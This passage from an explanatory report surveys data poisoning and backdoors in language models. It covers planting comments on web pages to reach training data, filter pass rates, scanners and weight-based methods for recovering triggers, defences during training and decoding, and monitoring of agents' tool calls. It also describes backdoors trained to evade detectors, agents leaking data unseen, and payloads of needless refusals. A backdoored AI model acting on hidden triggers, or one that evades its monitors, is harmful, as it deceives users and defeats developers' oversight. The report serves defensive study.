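or about 0.28%. The paper gives 0.27%, which is nearly three times the poison rate in its main experiments.

Wikipedia makes up much less of some newer datasets. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, from the OLMo developers, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.004% of the dataset's documents. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, Wikipedia's smaller share protects a model very little. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, and 6.5% of them is far more than 250 documents. Wikipedia's editors are probably better protection, because they would be likely to notice an attempt to alter anything close to 6.5% of it.

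### Planted comments

An outsider can't edit most web pages but can often comment on them. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments would reach a training set. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with planted ones, then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

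| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a short comment on a good page has little effect on the result. Pages with planted comments passed all three filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments.

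At an overall success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. Nearly 97% of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would have to try only about 6,000.

However, 250 comments are not equivalent to the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and contained no trigger, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some sites that display comments block automated ones, which would lower the share that gets through. The filtering results come from a single set of filters, and companies' private filters may remove more or less.

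Advertisements also let an outsider put words on other people's pages, but they did not work for the simulated attacker because their text does not end up in the plain text that developers train on.

The same study suggests several defences. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text, and could compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that users added. Website owners could require people to log in before commenting. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in the sample, so changing its default settings could protect a large part of the web.

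### Which poison a filter can see

Zhang and colleagues expect filters to catch some payloads more easily than others. A filter for high-perplexity text might catch gibberish, and a toxicity filter might catch some of the harmful answers in jailbreak poison. Poison that teaches the model false beliefs or trains it to repeat the prompt is in ordinary English, without the stray web code that many filters check for, so they think most filters would miss it. They did not test these predictions. They also note that protection depends on where the poison is, since the OLMo developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

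The gibberish backdoor may be both the easiest to plant and one of the easiest to filter out, because gibberish differs from nearly everything else on the web. A page that recommends a poor encryption setting is harder to catch because it looks like thousands of outdated tutorials written in good faith. Security scanners can flag openly insecure code, but they missed the poison used in some attacks on code models.

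Strict filters also remove good data. Filters that remove high-perplexity text can discard tables of measurements and text in rare languages, and Zhang and colleagues cite a warning that filters for toxic language can remove writing about the experiences of marginalised groups.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the poison meant to make a model output gibberish or repeat its prompt, but roughly two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. Rewriting is supposed to preserve what a page claims, so plausible false claims can get through.

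### False alarms in code

Schuster and colleagues, who attacked code-completion models in 2020, also tested ways to find the poisoned files. Two of the methods use a model's internal activity as it processes each training file. Activation clustering sorts the files into two groups by that activity and treats one group as poisoned. The spectral signature method finds the main direction in which the activity varies and flags the files that lie furthest along it. The table shows the range of results over eight combinations of model and attack.

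| Method | Poisoned files caught | Clean files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 73–100% | 34–88% |
| Spectral signature | 39–100% | 18–90% |

Even in the best case, the developer would have to throw away more than one clean file in six. The test also made the defender's job easier by allowing the use of the attacker's own poisoned files to set up the detector.

Simpler checks did not solve the problem either. If the attacker kept the poisoned files for one attack together in a single project, only 1.5% of projects would be larger. But projects of that size supplied about 42% of the training code, so a developer could hardly drop them all. A program for detecting copied code also failed to link the poisoned files to the project under attack. It matched an average of 42 lines between them, compared with 46 for randomly chosen files.

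The team had more success repairing the model. They removed the 80% of units in its last layer that were least active on clean code, then fine-tuned the model on clean code. After data poisoning, this cut the insecure first suggestions in GPT-2 from as much as 100% of tests to 0.1% or less. It worked less well on Pythia, where the success rate of one attack on a single project fell from 96.7% to 33.3%. The repair also made the models worse at ordinary completion. The correct answer was among the top five suggestions about two percentage points less often for GPT-2 and seven points less often for Pythia, a large loss of accuracy for a developer who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

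### Searching a model for an unknown trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to look for the backdoor in the model itself. There are far too many possible trigger phrases to try them all. But if the company can guess what the backdoor makes the model output, it can search for the trigger by repeatedly adjusting the input to make that output more probable.

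Such methods have worked poorly. Khilar cites results from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to recover planted triggers, in which they achieved a recall of about 0.16 out of 1 on Pythia models. The organisers described that as comparable to sampling sentences at random.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs no guess about either the trigger or the payload. It relies on three side effects of poisoning:

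- **Memorisation.** Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When the researchers gave a model only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message, it often wrote out parts of those examples. According to the technical paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the leaked text often included the trigger, the prompt and the payload.
- **Unusual processing.** The model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. If the payload is a fixed response, the output also becomes much less random.
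- **Imprecise triggers.** Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out strings that recur, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It only has to run the model, not retrain it, but it needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send requests to a commercial model can't use it.

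The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

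Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. Insecure code varies with the request, and the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models with a backdoor for it. Looking for a drop in randomness might work less well for a gibberish backdoor, since its output is more random than normal text.

Context triggers are also difficult for the scanner because people can express them in countless ways, so there is no single string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether memorised text would reveal a backdoor that responds to a certain kind of enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise rather than the full scanner, which collects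 text in many different ways.

Qin, Hua and colleagues focused on triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt that implies a certain year. They assumed the defender already knew the payload and could see inside the model. Their methods look for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the payload, then try to work out what that change represents. The methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

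*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques against several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself. A warning alone may be enough for a customer who can choose another supplier, but it is less useful to a developer who has spent months training the model and needs to know what to fix.

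Defenders also cannot count on finding a separate component to delete. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models and identified two groups of attention heads (small units that pass information between tokens): those that respond most to the trigger and those that normally determine the output language. Of all the heads identified, 18% to 43% were in both groups. Removing the heads that respond to the trigger could therefore damage the model's normal control of its output language.

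### Reading the trigger from the weights

In November 2026, Khilar described a method that finds part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the weights of the suspect model, the trusted model it started from, and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of that trusted model.

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the weights that read that token should have changed unusually. Let Δ*W* be the change in a set of weights, and let *x*(*k*) be the internal signal for token *k*, measured in the trusted model. The method first calculates

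σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖,

which is the size of the change's effect on that token. This is not very informative by itself, because fine-tuning of any kind tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated harmless versions gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in the harmless versions:

*z*(*k*) = ( σ(*k*) − μ(*k*) ) / *s*(*k*),

where μ(*k*) is the average score for that token in comparisons between harmless versions and *s*(*k*) is the standard deviation. It repeats this at several places in the early layers and reports the token with the highest *z* anywhere.

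Khilar wrote down the rules before building the test triggers. In all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, the token that the method ranked first, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, was part of the real trigger. The defender could then try phrases containing that token.

The method failed against attackers who designed their backdoors to evade it. Against one kind of attack, it succeeded on 0 of 16 models. In another test, Khilar trained the backdoor against the method's formula, and recovery fell from two out of two to zero. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy did not fall.

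The models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 500 million parameters, and had only one artificial task. Khilar also shows that the clue is not the backdoor itself, since the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after the researcher restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads.

The method needs a trusted starting model, which limits what it can find. If the poison was in the web pages used for pretraining, the starting model has the backdoor too, so subtracting its weights could remove the evidence. The method therefore suits a customer who suspects whoever fine-tuned the model rather than the pretraining data.

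### A defence during training

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose that a developer plant harmless backdoors of their own. During fine-tuning, the developer adds several triggers that each make the model produce a string of random words, then trains the model to answer normally when those triggers appear. Because the model tends to represent these triggers and the attacker's in partly similar ways, this training should also weaken its response to the attacker's trigger.

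The researchers poisoned 20% of 52,000 instruction examples, using four kinds of trigger and two payloads (rude answers and needless refusals). In Llama 2 and Qwen3 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded in 36% to 96% of tests without the defence and in at most 3.7% with it. The repair stage needed only 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples left most of the attacks largely intact.

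The defence made the Qwen model less useful. A Qwen model trained on clean data gave good answers to 90.4% of ordinary requests, compared with 76.6% to 88.9% for the defended models. The paper's claim that the method restores up to 98% of the original performance describes the best case.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Attacks that made a smaller Qwen model give rude answers succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with four defensive triggers, but 39% to 97% of the time with six. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger has no direct way to check which number works. Neither payload was insecure code, a data leak or an answer to a harmful request, so it is unclear whether the defence would stop those.

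### A defence while the model writes code

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, defend models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Catching an attack early is important because a manufacturer can't patch a flaw in a finished chip. The payload in their tests was a small hidden component that records the circuit's inputs without changing what the circuit does.

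They assume that the trigger is in wording that does not affect the circuit's function, such as a request for clean code. A small separate model reduces the request to its functional requirements. For each new token, the code model then calculates two sets of scores, one from the full request and one from the reduced version. The defence combines them as

score = reduced + e^(−β*D*) × (full − reduced),

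where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of scores are and β is a constant, normally 1.5. If they agree, *D* is close to 0 and the model follows the full request. If *D* is 2, the weight on the difference falls to e^(−3), or about 5%, so the model mostly ignores whatever was in the extra wording.

Without a defence, attacks on three models with 7 billion parameters succeeded about 89% of the time on a set of 156 tasks. The defence reduced that rate to 2.16%, and to 1.39% on a second set of 56 tasks. When GPT-5 paraphrased the requests first instead, attacks still succeeded an average of 24% of the time on the larger set, partly because the paraphrase often kept the trigger's meaning. The defended models' code passed its tests about as often as code from unpoisoned models, and sometimes more often.

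All three attacks tested put the trigger in wording that the defence removes, so the results don't test the defence's main assumption. Many attacks on ordinary code models use a context trigger that is part of the task, such as encrypting a file. A reduced version of the request would still have to mention the encryption, and both sets of scores would then favour the insecure code.

### Limits on what an agent may do

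An agent can't run a command that its environment blocks, whatever the trigger. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The developer can also withhold passwords, allow connections only to approved addresses, or require a person to approve certain actions.

These limits can block useful work, because agents often need to install software, read private files or contact other services. A backdoor can also use any permission the agent needs for its work. For example, an approved website may host files from strangers. The limits also do little about insecure code that the agent delivers to its user.

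Monitoring can cover some of the actions a developer has to permit, if it examines what the agent does and not just what it tells the user. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their agents' replies did not mention the leaks, so they built defences that inspect an agent's tool calls, the requests it makes to other programs. The team notes that two commercial filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop the leaks that Zhang and Pei planted, which looked like ordinary requests for information.

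A monitor could also watch the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier tests in which simple detectors recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given a random triggered input and a random normal one, they would have ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time. The detectors did not need to know the trigger, but the paper warns that they might fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

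### Who has the advantage?

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. It justifies publishing its results on this basis, since developers who know an attack is practical can prepare for it.

A filter needs to catch nearly all of the poison only if the attacker plants a lot of it. In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor at any model size tested. If an attacker plants *N* documents of the same kind, a filter that removes at least 1 − 100/*N* of them should therefore be enough. That is 60% of 250 documents, 96% of 2,500 and 99.6% of 25,000. A modest filter could stop an attacker who planted the bare minimum, but an attacker who expects a filter can plant more.

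False alarms make it hard to notice an attack. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 10 million documents, of which roughly one in 40,000 would be poisoned. Deleting them all would stop the attack and lose little data, but there would be too many to check by hand, so the developer wouldn't learn that anyone had tried it.

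Anthropic's argument that moving first puts the attacker at a disadvantage is strongest when the attacker has only one attempt. Over several years, an attacker can publish new poison for each new web crawl and type the trigger into each new model to see whether the last attempt worked. Graf and colleagues also assume that an attacker can test planted text on publicly available filters beforehand.

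The developer's chance to act later also helps only if the developer takes it. A company that stores its training data can search it again when better detectors appear. It can also withdraw or retrain a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Backdoors in released models

The attacks described so far were research experiments. They show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone has tried it on a commercial model.

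The Gaperon models contain confirmed, working trigger backdoors that came from poisoned pretraining data, and outside researchers have been able to study these models. Because the developers planted the triggers themselves, researchers can use the models to test defences and check a scanner's findings against the known triggers.

A hostile backdoor in a commercial model would be much harder to confirm. A user might notice that a phrase makes a chatbot behave strangely, but the cause could be a hidden instruction in the system prompt or an accidental weakness from ordinary training. To show that poisoning was the cause, someone would have to find the poisoned documents in the training data, or train a similar model without them and see whether the behaviour disappeared. For most commercial models, only the developer could do either.
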